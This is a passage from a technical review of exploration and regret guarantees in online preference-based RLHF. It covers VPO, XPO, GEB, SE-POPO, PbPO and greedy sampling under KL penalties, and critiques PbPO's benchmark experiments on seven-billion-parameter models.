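Li and colleagues accept that the losses used in practice by VPO, XPO and SELM, a related 2024 method, encourage exploration. But they object that VPO's implementation uses rejected responses in place of samples from the calibration policy π_c. The objection is fair because Cen and colleagues' proof requires that π_c not depend on the algorithm, and the rejected responses change during training.

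The argument is stronger for other penalties. Li and colleagues derive a bonus for the forward KL divergence, which averages over responses from the starting model π₀ instead of the learned policy π. The bonus is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses from π₀. Maximizing it pulls the policy back to the starting model, because the average is largest when π equals π₀. XPO has the opposite effect because it adds the same quantity to a loss that it minimizes.

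Their alternative, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), starts from the condition that raising a response's probability should increase the bonus more if past policies rarely produced that response. They use the starting model as a stand-in for the past policies. Under the KL penalty, one simple version of GEB is the average of −π(y|x) over responses from π₀.

XPO's bonus also satisfies the condition, but the two bonuses can have different effects because probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes a common response with probability 0.90, an occasional one with 0.09 and a rare one with 0.01. The table shows how much each bonus rises when training moves five percentage points of probability from one response to another (own calculation).

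| Shift of probability | XPO's bonus | GEB's simple bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Common to rare | 0.0335 | 0.0445 |
| Common to occasional | 0.0117 | 0.0405 |
| Occasional to common | 0.0243 | −0.0405 |

XPO's bonus rewards any departure from the starting model, including a shift of probability toward the response that model already produces most often. GEB's simple bonus penalizes that shift, while XPO relies on the preference labels to prevent it.

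GEB's condition is still only a rough measure of uncertainty, because a response that is rare under the starting model keeps its bonus even after later policies have produced it thousands of times. Li and colleagues prove that their bonuses satisfy the condition, but this is not a regret bound.

### Comparing two bad responses

Li and Yan object to how VPO chooses which responses to compare. They prove that it can perform badly for an exponentially long time even when its bonus works as intended.

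The example has one prompt and three possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and two bad ones with reward 0. The starting model gives all three the same probability. The calibration policy gives the good response more than half of its probability and splits the rest evenly between the bad ones.

Both responses in the first pair are bad with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. In that case, the label provides no information about the good response, so it can't counteract VPO's bonus, which lowers the good response's probability because the calibration policy favours that response. The fitted reward model gives the good response the lowest possible reward, 0, and at least one bad response the highest, R. The next policy generates the good response with probability at most 1/(2 + e^(R/β)), so both responses in the next pair are almost certainly bad.

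Li and Yan prove that this can continue for e^(R/β)/2 episodes if R/β is at least 3. With probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16%, every policy after the first has a penalized gap of at least 1/2 during these episodes, so regret grows linearly. With R = 1, this period lasts about 11,000 episodes for β = 0.1 and 243 million for β = 0.05 (own calculation). The factor e^(B/β) in Cen and colleagues' bound is therefore not just an artefact of their proof.

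VPO correctly treats the bad responses' advantage over the good one as uncertain. It fails because comparing two bad responses cannot reduce that uncertainty. However, the example depends on the calibration policy, and the proof does not apply if that policy is the uniform starting model.

PbPO's enhancer would solve this example quickly if each response had its own feature and the reference policy split its probability evenly between the bad responses. After n comparisons between the bad responses, a policy that always writes the good response scores 1.5/λ, while one that always writes a particular bad response scores 0.5/(λ + 2n). With λ = 1 and n = 8, the scores are 1.5 and 0.03, so the enhancer writes the good response (own calculation).

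### When one side almost always wins

XPO avoids that failure by comparing every new response with one from a fixed policy, but this can cause another failure. Li and Yan's second example also has three responses, with rewards 0, R − 2 and R. The starting model writes the worst response with probability 1 − 2/M and each of the others with probability 1/M, where 4 ≤ M ≤ e^(R/β) and β ≤ 1.

In each comparison, the starting model usually supplies the worst response, and the other two responses beat it almost every time. Both therefore always win in the collected data, and the optimistic fit gives both the maximum reward R. The policy then splits its probability evenly between them, even though the true reward of one is higher by 2.

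With probability at least 1/64, this lasts for the smaller of M and e^R/2 episodes, with a penalized gap of at least 0.01 in each episode. This bound is small because it has to hold for every β up to 1. With β = 0.1 and M far below e^(R/β), the gap is about 0.93 (own calculation). The delay is exponential in R only if M is too, which means the starting model almost never writes either good response. Xie and colleagues' general result allows XPO to sample the second response from a mixture of all earlier policies, but the proposition does not cover that version.

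This example shows why a learner gains so little information from near-certain preferences. With R = 10, an annotator prefers the worst response to the middle one about once in 3,000 comparisons, and to the best one about once in 22,000. To tell the two good responses apart, the learner has to wait for these rare events. If the learner compared the two directly, the better one would win 88% of the time, and a majority of five labels would identify it with about 99% probability (own calculation).

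PbPO's exploration rule has the same weakness in this example. Suppose the reference policy is evenly split between the two good responses, and all comparisons so far have included the worst one. With λ = 1, after 100 such comparisons divided equally between the good responses, the worst response scores 0.00993 and each good response scores 0.00980. The enhancer therefore picks the worst response again, and it would do so after any number of these comparisons. The min-max step can also leave the reference policy unchanged, as long as the confidence set contains reward models that rank either good response first (own argument). Because PbPO's covariance matrix weights all comparisons equally, the κ in Jia's bound corresponds to a real effect in this example.

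### Measuring a large difference in small steps

Exponential dependence on the reward range comes from comparing responses of very unequal quality, which a learner can often avoid. Xie and colleagues instead described the dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, and said that it appeared in all earlier guarantees.

Estimating a reward difference of 10 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 labels by direct comparison. If four intermediate responses spaced 2 apart are available, the learner can instead measure five differences of 2 and add them up. This takes about 190 labels per difference, or 950 in total (own calculation).

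Li and Yan's algorithm uses comparisons of this kind by letting the calibration policy change. It keeps the optimistic reward fit but measures value relative to the current policy πᵏ. The bonus is α times the largest value over π of

J_β(π, r) − J(πᵏ, r).

The next policy maximizes J_β under the resulting reward model. The pair in episode k contains one response from πᵏ⁻¹ and one from πᵏ. The learner chose πᵏ partly because its advantage over πᵏ⁻¹ was uncertain, and comparing their responses tests that advantage directly. In the example with rewards 0, R − 2 and R, once two successive policies each split roughly evenly between the two good responses, about half the pairs compare one good response with the other.

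Like PbPO, the algorithm uses the previous policy for one side of each comparison. But the other side uses an optimistic policy whose shortfall counts toward the regret, including any shortfall caused by exploration.

The proof considers each pair of possible responses separately. If two responses have similar rewards, their labels are informative and the learner soon ranks them correctly. If their rewards are far apart, the labels give little information about the exact difference, but the learner does not need a precise estimate because the learned policy soon becomes unlikely to produce the worse response.

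SE-POPO, proposed by Chen, Chen, Sun and Zhang (2025) in *Avoiding exp(R_max) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-Based Exploration*, had already obtained a sample bound that is polynomial in the reward range. It applies optimism to the probability of winning a comparison instead of the reward itself. Li and colleagues give its bonus as the average of

σ(−β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)))

over responses from the starting model. If a response's implied reward falls from −10 to −20, XPO's bonus grows in proportion to that fall, but SE-POPO's rises by only about 0.00005 (own calculation). The learner therefore gains almost nothing from making an already extreme reward estimate more extreme.

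Labels measure winning probabilities directly, so a bound on the shortfall in winning probability need not include κ. Converting this bound into one on rewards is the difficult step. SE-POPO does this in stages, replacing the policy that generates the other response in each comparison as the learned policy improves.

Suppose the best response has a reward 10 higher than the current comparison response. If the learner's winning probability is within 0.1 of the best response's, it wins at least 90% of the time, so its response has a reward about 2.2 higher than the comparison response. The learner's response then becomes the new comparison response, and the process repeats. Four stages reduce the shortfall from 10 to about 1.6, where an error in winning probability no longer translates into a huge error in reward (own calculation for single responses). The number of stages grows roughly in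 proportion to the reward range, whereas κ grows exponentially with it.

### What the polynomial bound costs

For β = 0, Li and Yan's regret bound is of order

(A^(3/2) R^(3/2) + A²R) √K,

ignoring logarithms, where A is the number of possible responses. For β > 0, the bound also depends on how well the starting model agrees with the annotators. Suppose that whenever annotators favour one response over another by odds of at least τ, the starting model makes the better response at most M times less probable than the worse one. Then, with high probability, the regret is at most

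(τ + M^β K^((β+1)/(β+2))) × (a polynomial in A, R and log K).

A poor starting model does limited damage if β is small. With M = 10,000 and β = 0.1, M^β is only about 2.5. In the second example, sampling from the starting model, as XPO does, can lead to regret proportional to M.

In exchange, the bound grows faster with K. The table compares the K-dependent part of this bound with √K after a million episodes and gives the exponential factor in VPO's bound for B = 1 (own calculation).

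| β | Exponent of K | K^((β+1)/(β+2)) | √K | VPO's factor e^(2B + B/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.505 | 1,071 | 1,000 | 4 × 10²² |
| 0.1 | 0.524 | 1,390 | 1,000 | 163,000 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 |

At β = 0.1, the slower rate makes this part of the bound 39% larger after a million episodes, while VPO's exponential factor makes its bound 163,000 times larger. If all the other factors were equal, VPO's bound would be smaller only after about 10²¹⁹ episodes. Reducing K^(−1/(β+2)) to 0.01 takes about 15,800 labelled episodes at β = 0.1, compared with 10,000 at a √K rate. At β = 1 it takes a million, so the slower rate requires many more labels when the penalty is strong (own calculation).

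Li and Yan conjecture, without proof, that removing the exponential dependence always requires a slower rate in K. They argue that a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, which slows learning. But a large β also leaves little to learn, since even a learner that never changes the starting model has a penalized gap of at most R²/(8β) per episode, which is 0.0125 for R = 1 and β = 10 (own derivation from Hoeffding's lemma). The bound is therefore weakest for large β, when exploration matters least, which suggests that a better analysis could improve it.

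The bound's polynomial dependence on A is a much greater obstacle for language models, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Li and Yan prove their result only for a multi-armed bandit, with no prompts and no features that would let the learner generalize across responses. Even with 1,000 possible responses and β = 0, the term A²R√K falls below the trivial bound RK only after 10¹² episodes (own calculation).

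## Regret when the policy is kept close to a reference model

The √K bounds for PbPO apply to regret measured by reward alone. Most developers instead train on J_β, which includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀ (often called the "reference model"). Regret in J_β can grow as slowly as log K, and some learners achieve this rate without any exploration rule.

### The penalized optimum

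For a reward function r, the policy that maximizes J_β is

π_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of e^(r(x,y)/β) over responses from π₀, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, call this the Gibbs distribution. It reweights the starting model's responses and favours those with high rewards.

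Suppose a good response has reward 1 and an ordinary one has reward 0.5, and the starting model writes the good one 1% of the time and the ordinary one otherwise. With β = 1, the best policy writes the good response 1.6% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 60% of the time. With β = 0.02, the ordinary response's probability falls to about one in a billion, but not to zero (own calculation).

The best policy therefore keeps some probability on every response that the starting model can give. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that, for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the best policy multiplies or divides the starting model's probability for a response by at most e^(1/β). Without a penalty, the best policy can drop every response except the one with the highest reward.

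### Why a small reward error costs so little

Suppose the learner uses the Gibbs policy π for an estimated reward r̂, while π_β⋆ is the Gibbs policy for the true reward. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, derives an exact formula for the gap:

J_β(π_β⋆) − J_β(π) = β · KL(π, π_β⋆).

A small error in r̂ changes the policy slightly, and J_β is almost flat near its maximum, so the gap is roughly proportional to the square of the error. The gap is at most V/(2β), where V is the largest variance of the error r⋆ − r̂ under any Gibbs policy for a mixture of r⋆ and r̂ (own derivation).

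Suppose the starting model produces two responses equally often. The true reward is higher for the first by D, but the learner's estimate is higher for the second by D. Without a penalty, the learner always produces the second response and loses D. With a penalty of weight β, it loses D · tanh(D/(2β)), where tanh(z) is close to z for small z and close to 1 for large z (own calculation).

| True difference D | Loss without a penalty | Gap with β = 1 | Gap with β = 0.01 |
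|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0046 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 |

With β = 1, reducing the error tenfold reduces the gap a hundredfold. With β = 0.01, this happens only when the error is well below 0.01, because the penalty is too weak to make a difference for larger errors.

### From squared errors to logarithmic regret

After k comparisons, the estimation error is typically of order 1/√k. If each episode's gap equals this error, the gaps over K = 10,000 episodes add up to about 199, close to 2√K. If each gap equals the squared error, 1/k, they add up to 9.8, close to log K (own calculation).

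The same change shortens the proof for linear rewards. In Jia's proof, the square root of K comes from using the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to bound a sum of uncertainties in terms of the sum of their squares. With a penalty, the gap already depends on the squared uncertainty, so this step is unnecessary, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of squares by about d log K.

The squared error still has to be small on the responses that determine the gap, and these may come from a different policy than the one that collected the data. Zhao and colleagues solve this with optimism. If the estimated reward is at least as high as the true one for every response, the squared error averaged over the learner's own responses, which are the ones it has been sampling, is enough to limit the gap.

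With high probability, their regret is at most of order

(1/β) · d_R · log(𝒩K),

where 𝒩 is the number of candidate reward models and d_R is the eluder dimension, which limits how much new responses can keep surprising the learner. For linear rewards, d_R is about d, apart from a logarithm. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the first logarithmic bound for online learning with this objective that does not assume good coverage in advance. A version for step-by-step decisions has an additional factor of H².

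The number of samples needed for a gap of ε then grows as 1/(βε) instead of 1/ε². With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these leading terms are 1,000 and 10,000. They are equal at ε = 0.1, and the first is smaller only when ε is less than β (own calculation). In this theorem, the learner sees a noisy score for each response, not a comparison.

### Other penalties and two sampling rules

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the result to comparisons and to many other penalties. An f-divergence is the average of f(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses from π₀, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty. The best policy becomes

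π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · h((r(x,y) − λ(x))/β),

where h is the inverse function of the derivative f′, and λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem requires that this inverse exist and that f′ be undefined at zero, so that the best policy never drops a response completely. This rules out the plain chi-squared penalty, but not a mixture of chi-squared and KL.

The first sampling rule is optimistic. In episode k, the learner compares a response from the current policy πᵏ with one from the previous policy πᵏ⁻¹, as in Li and Yan's algorithm. The learner then fits a reward model to all labels so far and adds a bonus to each response's reward for its uncertainty relative to πᵏ's responses. The best policy for the resulting reward becomes πᵏ⁺¹.

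The regret is at most of order (C/β) · d_R · log(𝒩K/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues attribute an extra factor of e^(1/β) to preference feedback, but this theorem is also for preference feedback, and its bound has no such factor for the KL penalty, where C = 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so κ is only about 5. A wider reward range would introduce a factor of about κ² (own derivation).

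The constant C depends on the penalty. If u is the ratio of the best policy's probability for a response to the starting model's, C is the largest value of 1/(u · f″(u)) (own derivation). This expression equals 1/(1 + 2u) for a mixture of KL and chi-squared, which is always below 1. For the forward KL divergence, which averages over the starting model's responses, it equals u. Suppose the starting model writes a response with reward 1 once in 1,000 times, all other responses have reward 0, and β = 0.1. The best policy under forward KL writes the good response about 90% of the time, so C is at least 900 (own calculation). The bound is logarithmic in K for every divergence, but C can be large enough to make it useless.

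The second rule avoids calculating uncertainty. Wu and colleagues point out that a given reward error changes a response's probability more where the slope h′ is larger. They define an exploration policy π′ with probabilities proportional to π₀ · h′, and two variants, π⁺ and π⁻, which multiply these probabilities by e^r and e^(−r) respectively and rescale them. For each prompt, the learner either samples both responses from π′ or samples one from π⁺ and one from π⁻, choosing the second option with probability at least one half.

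Under the KL penalty, h′ equals h, so π′ is the current policy. Under the mixture of KL and chi-squared, π′ differs from the current policy. For example, if the current policy has made one response ten times as probable as under the starting model and left another unchanged, π′ favours the first over the second by a factor of only 1.4 (own calculation).

The guarantee for this second rule is weaker. As K tends to infinity, the final policy's gap is of order d/K with high probability. With 25 features, for example, the limiting probability that the gap exceeds twice the typical bound is at most about 2% (own calculation from the formula). The guarantee does not cover early episodes, so it does not bound the sum of the gaps over all episodes. Wu and colleagues claim logarithmic regret for both rules in their conclusion, but they prove it only for the optimistic one.

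### Greedy sampling without an exploration rule

A greedy learner fits a reward model and uses its Gibbs policy without a bonus. This takes much less computation than searching for an enhancer. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that the enhancer method of Xiong and colleagues needs at least about d episodes, with a new exploration policy in each.

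*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* analyses a version that compares one response from the greedy policy with one from the starting model. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most of order

e^(1/β) · d_R · log(𝒩K/δ).

The greedy learner still explores because its policy chooses responses at random. Even if the learner badly underestimates a response's reward, the policy gives that response at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under the reference model, so the learner eventually samples it and corrects the estimate. The proof uses the same bound on probability ratios to replace the policies that determine the gap with those that collected the data. This introduces a factor of e^(1/β), which optimism avoids.

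The same idea works for a fixed dataset. If its comparisons cover the starting model's responses, the number of comparisons needed to reach a gap of ε grows as 1/ε, but again with a factor exponential in 1/β.

### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

Kang proves that greedy learning can do even better under a different measure, which Kang calls temperature-zero regret. This is the difference in true reward between the best response and the one that the fitted reward model ranks highest after each episode, summed over all episodes. Its expected value stays below a fixed constant, however many episodes there are.

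The learner uses passive exploration, sampling both responses from its current Gibbs policy. The theorem needs all of these conditions:

- Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the class of candidate reward models contains the true reward.
- The class is compact, which means that a finite number of its members can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy, and that limits of members also belong to it. Each reward must also vary continuously with the response.
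- For every reward model in the class and almost every prompt, there is a single best response that beats all others by at least a fixed margin.
- The learner finds an exact maximum-likelihood fit in every episode.
- β and the starting model stay fixed, and the top-ranked response must be one that the starting model can write.

Under these conditions, any reward model that ranks the wrong responses first on a noticeable share of prompts also predicts the labels noticeably worse than the true reward model does. The probability that such a model still fits the data best after k comparisons falls exponentially with k, so the sum of these probabilities over k converges and the total regret is finite.

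The margin condition is stronger than it looks because it applies to every candidate reward model, not just the true one. Two reward models that differ by less than half the margin on every response must agree on the best response. If any reward model in the class can be changed continuously into any other without leaving the class, then all of them agree on the best response to almost every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn (own argument). Jia's linear class fails the condition because it includes the zero vector, which ranks all responses equally. The theorem is informative only for classes made up of separate groups of reward models.

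Kang acknowledges that the reward class in the accompanying simulation also violates the margin condition. With six possible responses and β between 1/3 and 1, the loss from the top-ranked response still fell almost to zero well before episode 100. This suggests that the condition is not necessary in easy cases like the selected problem, where the best response led by at least 0.27 on every prompt.

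### How the constants grow as the penalty weakens

The next table compares the factors that depend on β. Its values for Kang's theorem apply when rewards lie between −1 and 1 after centring. In that case, the probability ratios reduce the evidence from each comparison by a factor of up to e^(4/β), and the length of the learning phase depends on the square of that factor (own calculation).

| β | Optimistic, KL penalty: 1/β | Greedy: e^(1/β) | Top-ranked response: e^(8/β) |
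|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 | 8.9 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ |
| 0.02 | 50 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 5.2 × 10¹⁷³ |

Any valid regret bound for greedy sampling must contain a constant of at least order e^(1/(8β)) (own argument). In the example by Xie and colleagues where passive exploration fails, the greedy policy also starts as π₀, so adding a comparison response from π₀ does not help. If ties favour the starting model, the greedy learner can be stuck for as long as online DPO.

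Large probability ratios also occur in practice. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite a training run in which the trained policy's probability for a response was on average more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times the starting model's. A Gibbs policy can reach such a ratio only if the range of rewards is at least 25 times β.

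The simulations with greedy sampling do not test small values of β, where the factor e^(1/β) is large. In the original paper, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods, but β was 1, so the factor was just 2.7.

### Preferences that no reward function can represent

Ye and colleagues assume no reward function and allow any set of preference probabilities, including cycles. They treat training as a game between two policies, each scored by how often its responses are preferred, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The target is the Nash policy, which no other policy can beat once the penalties are included. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with equal probability, and the starting model generates all three equally often, the Nash policy does too. The main policy is the Nash policy of the best-fitting preference model, and an enhancer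 chosen for uncertainty generates the other response. At least one round's policy is within ε of the target after a number of rounds that depends on the complexity of the preference model, with a batch size of order 1/ε². *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* later proved logarithmic regret for this game without an enhancer, again with a constant that is exponential in 1/β.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses a more structured model. The probability that y¹ beats y² is σ(φ(y¹) · Θφ(y²)), where the matrix Θ changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. With two features, the preference can depend on the angle from one feature vector to the other, so three responses spaced 120 degrees apart can each beat the next about 70% of the time (own example). Lee and colleagues show that the gap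 is quadratic in the estimation error for any strongly convex penalty, so fast learning does not depend on the KL divergence. Their greedy learner's regret is at most of the order of the smaller of κd⁴(log K)²/(βc) and d²√(κK/c), apart from a further logarithm in the second term. Here c measures how well a fixed exploration policy covers the least covered direction in feature space, and it is at most 1/d. That policy supplies one response in every comparison, so the theorem assumes good exploration, whereas PbPO has to search for it. In return, the constant no longer grows exponentially in 1/β.

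### Why the theorems do not conflict

| Result | Objective | Sampling rule | Regret over K episodes | Hidden dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia | Reward only | Enhancer against previous policy | √K | κ and d |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reward minus KL penalty | Optimistic policy, with scores | log K | 1/β |
| Wu and colleagues | Reward minus f-divergence | Optimistic policy against previous policy | log K | C/β, and κ² for wider rewards |
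| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | Reward minus KL penalty | Greedy policy against starting model | log K | e^(1/β) |
| Kang | Reward of the top-ranked response | Both responses from greedy policy | Bounded | Margin, and e^(8/β) |
| Lee and colleagues | Penalized preference game | Greedy policy against exploration policy | Smaller of (log K)² and √K | Coverage c, and d⁴/β or d² |

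Jia's lower bound of order d√K does not apply to J_β. In its hard example, rewards differ by at most d/√K, which is too little to justify moving far from the starting model. Even a learner that never changes that model therefore has a total penalized regret of at most d²/(8β). With ten features and β = 0.1, this limit is 125 for any number of episodes. Without the penalty, regret must be at least 250 after 10,000 episodes and about 7,900 after ten million (own calculation).

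When the penalty is weak, regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes, K. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves lower bounds for a learner that chooses among A responses and sees noisy scores. If β is below √(A/K), regret must grow as √(AK), apart from a factor of log A. If β is above that threshold, the lower bound is of order (A/β) · log(β²K/A). With 100 responses and β = 0.05, β reaches the threshold at 40,000 episodes (own calculation). With fewer episodes, the problem is about as hard as one without a penalty.

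Penalized regret also compares the learner with a different policy, π_β⋆, which may earn less reward than the unpenalized best policy π⋆. The learner's reward falls short of π⋆'s by at most the penalized gap plus β · KL(π⋆, π₀). If π⋆ always writes a response that the starting model produces once in a million times, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats. With β = 0.02, the learner could then earn up to 0.28 less reward per episode than π⋆, even with a penalized gap of zero (own calculation).

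To match π⋆, a learner must therefore shrink β as K grows. For the optimistic bounds with a KL penalty, the best choice of β is proportional to 1/√K, and the regret in reward is again of order √K. For greedy sampling, β can shrink only about as fast as 1/log K, because otherwise e^(1/β) outgrows K. With β = 2/log K, the extra loss is at most 0.14 times the KL divergence of π⋆ from π₀ after a million episodes, and still 0.07 times after a trillion (own derivation). Greedy sampling is efficient when the developer wants the policy to stay near the starting model, but its guarantee is very weak when the best responses are far from that model.

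## What the experiments measured

The theorems describe idealized algorithms, so only experiments can show whether guided exploration helps train an actual language model. PbPO scored well above the baseline methods, but most of its lead seems to come from the pessimistic policy update, not from the choice of comparisons.

### PbPO's benchmark scores

Jia trained two seven-billion-parameter models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B, for 300 episodes of 32 preference pairs each. GPT-4 labeled all 9,600 pairs in each run. Jia tested the models on five sets of questions with known answers: BBH (reasoning puzzles), AGIEval (exam questions), ARC-C (school science), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three random seeds.

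The baselines are offline and online versions of DPO and PPO, plus Best-of-N distillation, which trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring of ten sampled responses.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B, average | Qwen2-7B, average |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 65.9 |
| Offline PPO | 49.2 | 67.2 |
| Online DPO | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO | 49.9 | 67.6 |
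| Best-of-N distillation | 49.6 | 67.5 |
| PbPO, sequence-level, 100 episodes | 52.7 | 69.0 |
| PbPO, sequence-level, 300 episodes | 57.1 | 71.8 |
| PbPO, token-level, 100 episodes | 52.7 | 69.2 |
| PbPO, token-level, 300 episodes | 57.6 | 72.4 |

Token-level PbPO finished 6.8 points above the best baseline on LLaMA2-7B and 4.8 points above it on Qwen2-7B. After 100 episodes (3,200 labels), both versions of PbPO already averaged higher than every baseline. Progress then slowed. With the sequence-level reward model on LLaMA2-7B, three successive blocks of 100 episodes added 4.3, 3.0 and 1.4 points.

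Jia writes that PbPO beats the baselines on all five benchmarks. The one exception is BBH with Qwen2-7B, where Best-of-N distillation scored 68.2 and the better version of PbPO scored 68.0. Between episodes 200 and 300 of training, sequence-level PbPO's score on AGIEval fell by 0.3 points with LLaMA2-7B and 1.0 with Qwen2-7B. These drops don't contradict the earlier argument that an exact solution never makes the policy worse, because that argument concerns true reward and the practical algorithm isn't exact.

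### Where each reward model leads

The two reward models ended within 0.6 points of each other on average, but the difference varied by benchmark. The table gives the token-level score minus the sequence-level score after 300 episodes.

| Benchmark | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| AGIEval | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| ARC-C | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| MMLU | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | +2.1 | +2.0 |

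Jia concludes that token-level reward models do better on tasks with many reasoning steps, and names BBH, ARC-C and GSM8K. Only the GSM8K results clearly support this. The reported spread between seeds is 0.3 to 0.6 points for most of these scores, which is as large as the differences on BBH and ARC-C. The sequence-level lead on MMLU is only slightly larger than the spread, although it is the same size on both models.

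The GSM8K result is plausible because a math solution can go wrong at one identifiable step. But it comes from a single benchmark, and the experiment did not test whether the token scores dropped at the incorrect steps.

### Which part of PbPO produces the gain

Jia tested what each half of an episode contributes by removing one at a time, using LLaMA2-7B and four of the benchmarks (all but BBH). One version had no enhancer and sampled both responses from the reference policy. The other kept the enhancer but replaced the min-max step with ordinary reward fitting followed by policy training. Full PbPO reached the highest plateau on all four benchmarks. The version without the enhancer ended lower, and the version without the min-max step did much worse. The paper shows these results only as curves.

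Guided collection therefore helped, but less than the policy update did. One would expect the opposite from the regret proof, because the √K rate depends on the enhancer, not the min-max step.

The online PPO baseline resembles a version with neither part, since it samples from the current policy and fits a reward model in the usual way. If the implementations were otherwise the same, comparing the four versions would show whether the enhancer also helps a learner that is not pessimistic. Jia doesn't make this comparison, which would help a developer who already runs ordinary online PPO decide whether to change only the data collection.

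The weight βᵣ, which sets how strongly the reward model must fit the labels, mattered little once it was large enough. The experiments tested values of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.1, and the two largest gave the best results, which were similar. With βᵣ = 0, the reward model failed to learn, as expected.

The sweep stops too early to show that βᵣ needs no fine-tuning, though Jia takes it as evidence of this. As βᵣ grows, the reward model approaches the ordinary best fit and the pessimism disappears. If pessimism causes the gain, accuracy must fall again at some larger βᵣ, but it does not fall up to 0.1. A run with a larger value, such as βᵣ = 10, would help to show whether the min-max step works because it is pessimistic or because it alternates between updating the reward model and the policy (own argument).

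Jia tried reward models from OpenLLaMA-3B to LLaMA2-70B and found that the smaller ones improved faster at first but levelled off lower. The regret bound explains only the difference in early speed. A larger frozen model usually supplies more features, and more features need more labels. The bound doesn't explain why larger models levelled off higher, because the theorem assumes that the features can reproduce the true reward exactly, whatever the model's size. In practice, a small model's features probably miss some of what GPT-4 rewards, and more labels don't fix that.

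### Were the baselines treated equally?

The comparison with the baselines is hard to interpret because Jia doesn't report the size of the offline dataset, how he tuned the baselines, or who labelled the pairs for the online baselines.

The paper omits which model labelled the data for its online DPO baseline, and this may be a serious omission. The baseline follows Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method in which the model being trained also judges its own responses. If the baseline was labelled this way, its labels came from a seven-billion-parameter model while PbPO's came from GPT-4, and part of PbPO's lead would come from the better judge. The comparison is much fairer if GPT-4 labelled both.

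The offline and online data also differ in source as well as timing. The offline responses came from several models, including LLaMA2-70B-Chat and Qwen2-72B, so the offline baselines were trained on comparisons between responses that a seven-billion-parameter policy might rarely write. PbPO also trains an enhancer and repeatedly updates its reward model, so equal numbers of labels would not mean equal computation.

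The experiment measured accuracy on questions with known answers, which is different from the expected reward J in the theorems, and it did not measure regret. The preference labels came from GPT-4 rather than from people, and on mathematics problems they may mostly reflect GPT-4's knowledge of the right answer. Both base models are small and old (LLaMA2 is from 2023 and Qwen2 from 2024), and a stronger model may gain less from this kind of training.

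### 9,600 labels and the sample-size formula

The regret theorem cannot explain why PbPO worked with only 9,600 labels. With LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 features, B = 1 and a target gap of ε = 0.1, the leading term in Jia's sample-size corollary, κ²d²/ε², is about 150 billion labels, or 16 million times the number he used. By the same formula, 9,600 labels would be enough only if the reward model had a single feature (own calculation).

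The exploration rule would also behave oddly with the theorem's settings. With δ = 0.05 and the unspecified factor set to 1, λ would be about 49,800. At that value, even 9,600 comparisons in a single direction would lower that direction's score by less than half, and the enhancer would simply be the policy whose average features lie farthest from the reference policy's (own calculation). Jia doesn't report the λ he used, but it was presumably much smaller.

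More likely, the problem is far easier than the worst case. The starting model already answers about half the questions correctly, and a few directions in feature space may account for most of GPT-4's preferences. A bound that used the number of those directions in place of 4,096 might be informative about this experiment. Theorem 1 is not, and it covers a different algorithm from the practical one.

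### Exploration bonuses on an eight-billion-parameter model

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They tested four methods, each starting from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained for three rounds with the same sampling rule. All four used the same eight-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller.

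The passive method was online DPO. The other three methods, XPO, POPO (from the same work as SE-POPO) and the paper's own DEPO, add an exploration bonus to its objective. DEPO's bonus depends on how well past comparisons cover each pair. The table gives results after the third round. "Familiar prompts" are new prompts of the same kind as those in training.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU | Win rate, familiar prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts |
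|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 71.8 | 62.6 | – | – |
| Online DPO | 36.1 | 77.4 | 63.1 | 72.5 | 91.2 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 78.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 | 91.6 |
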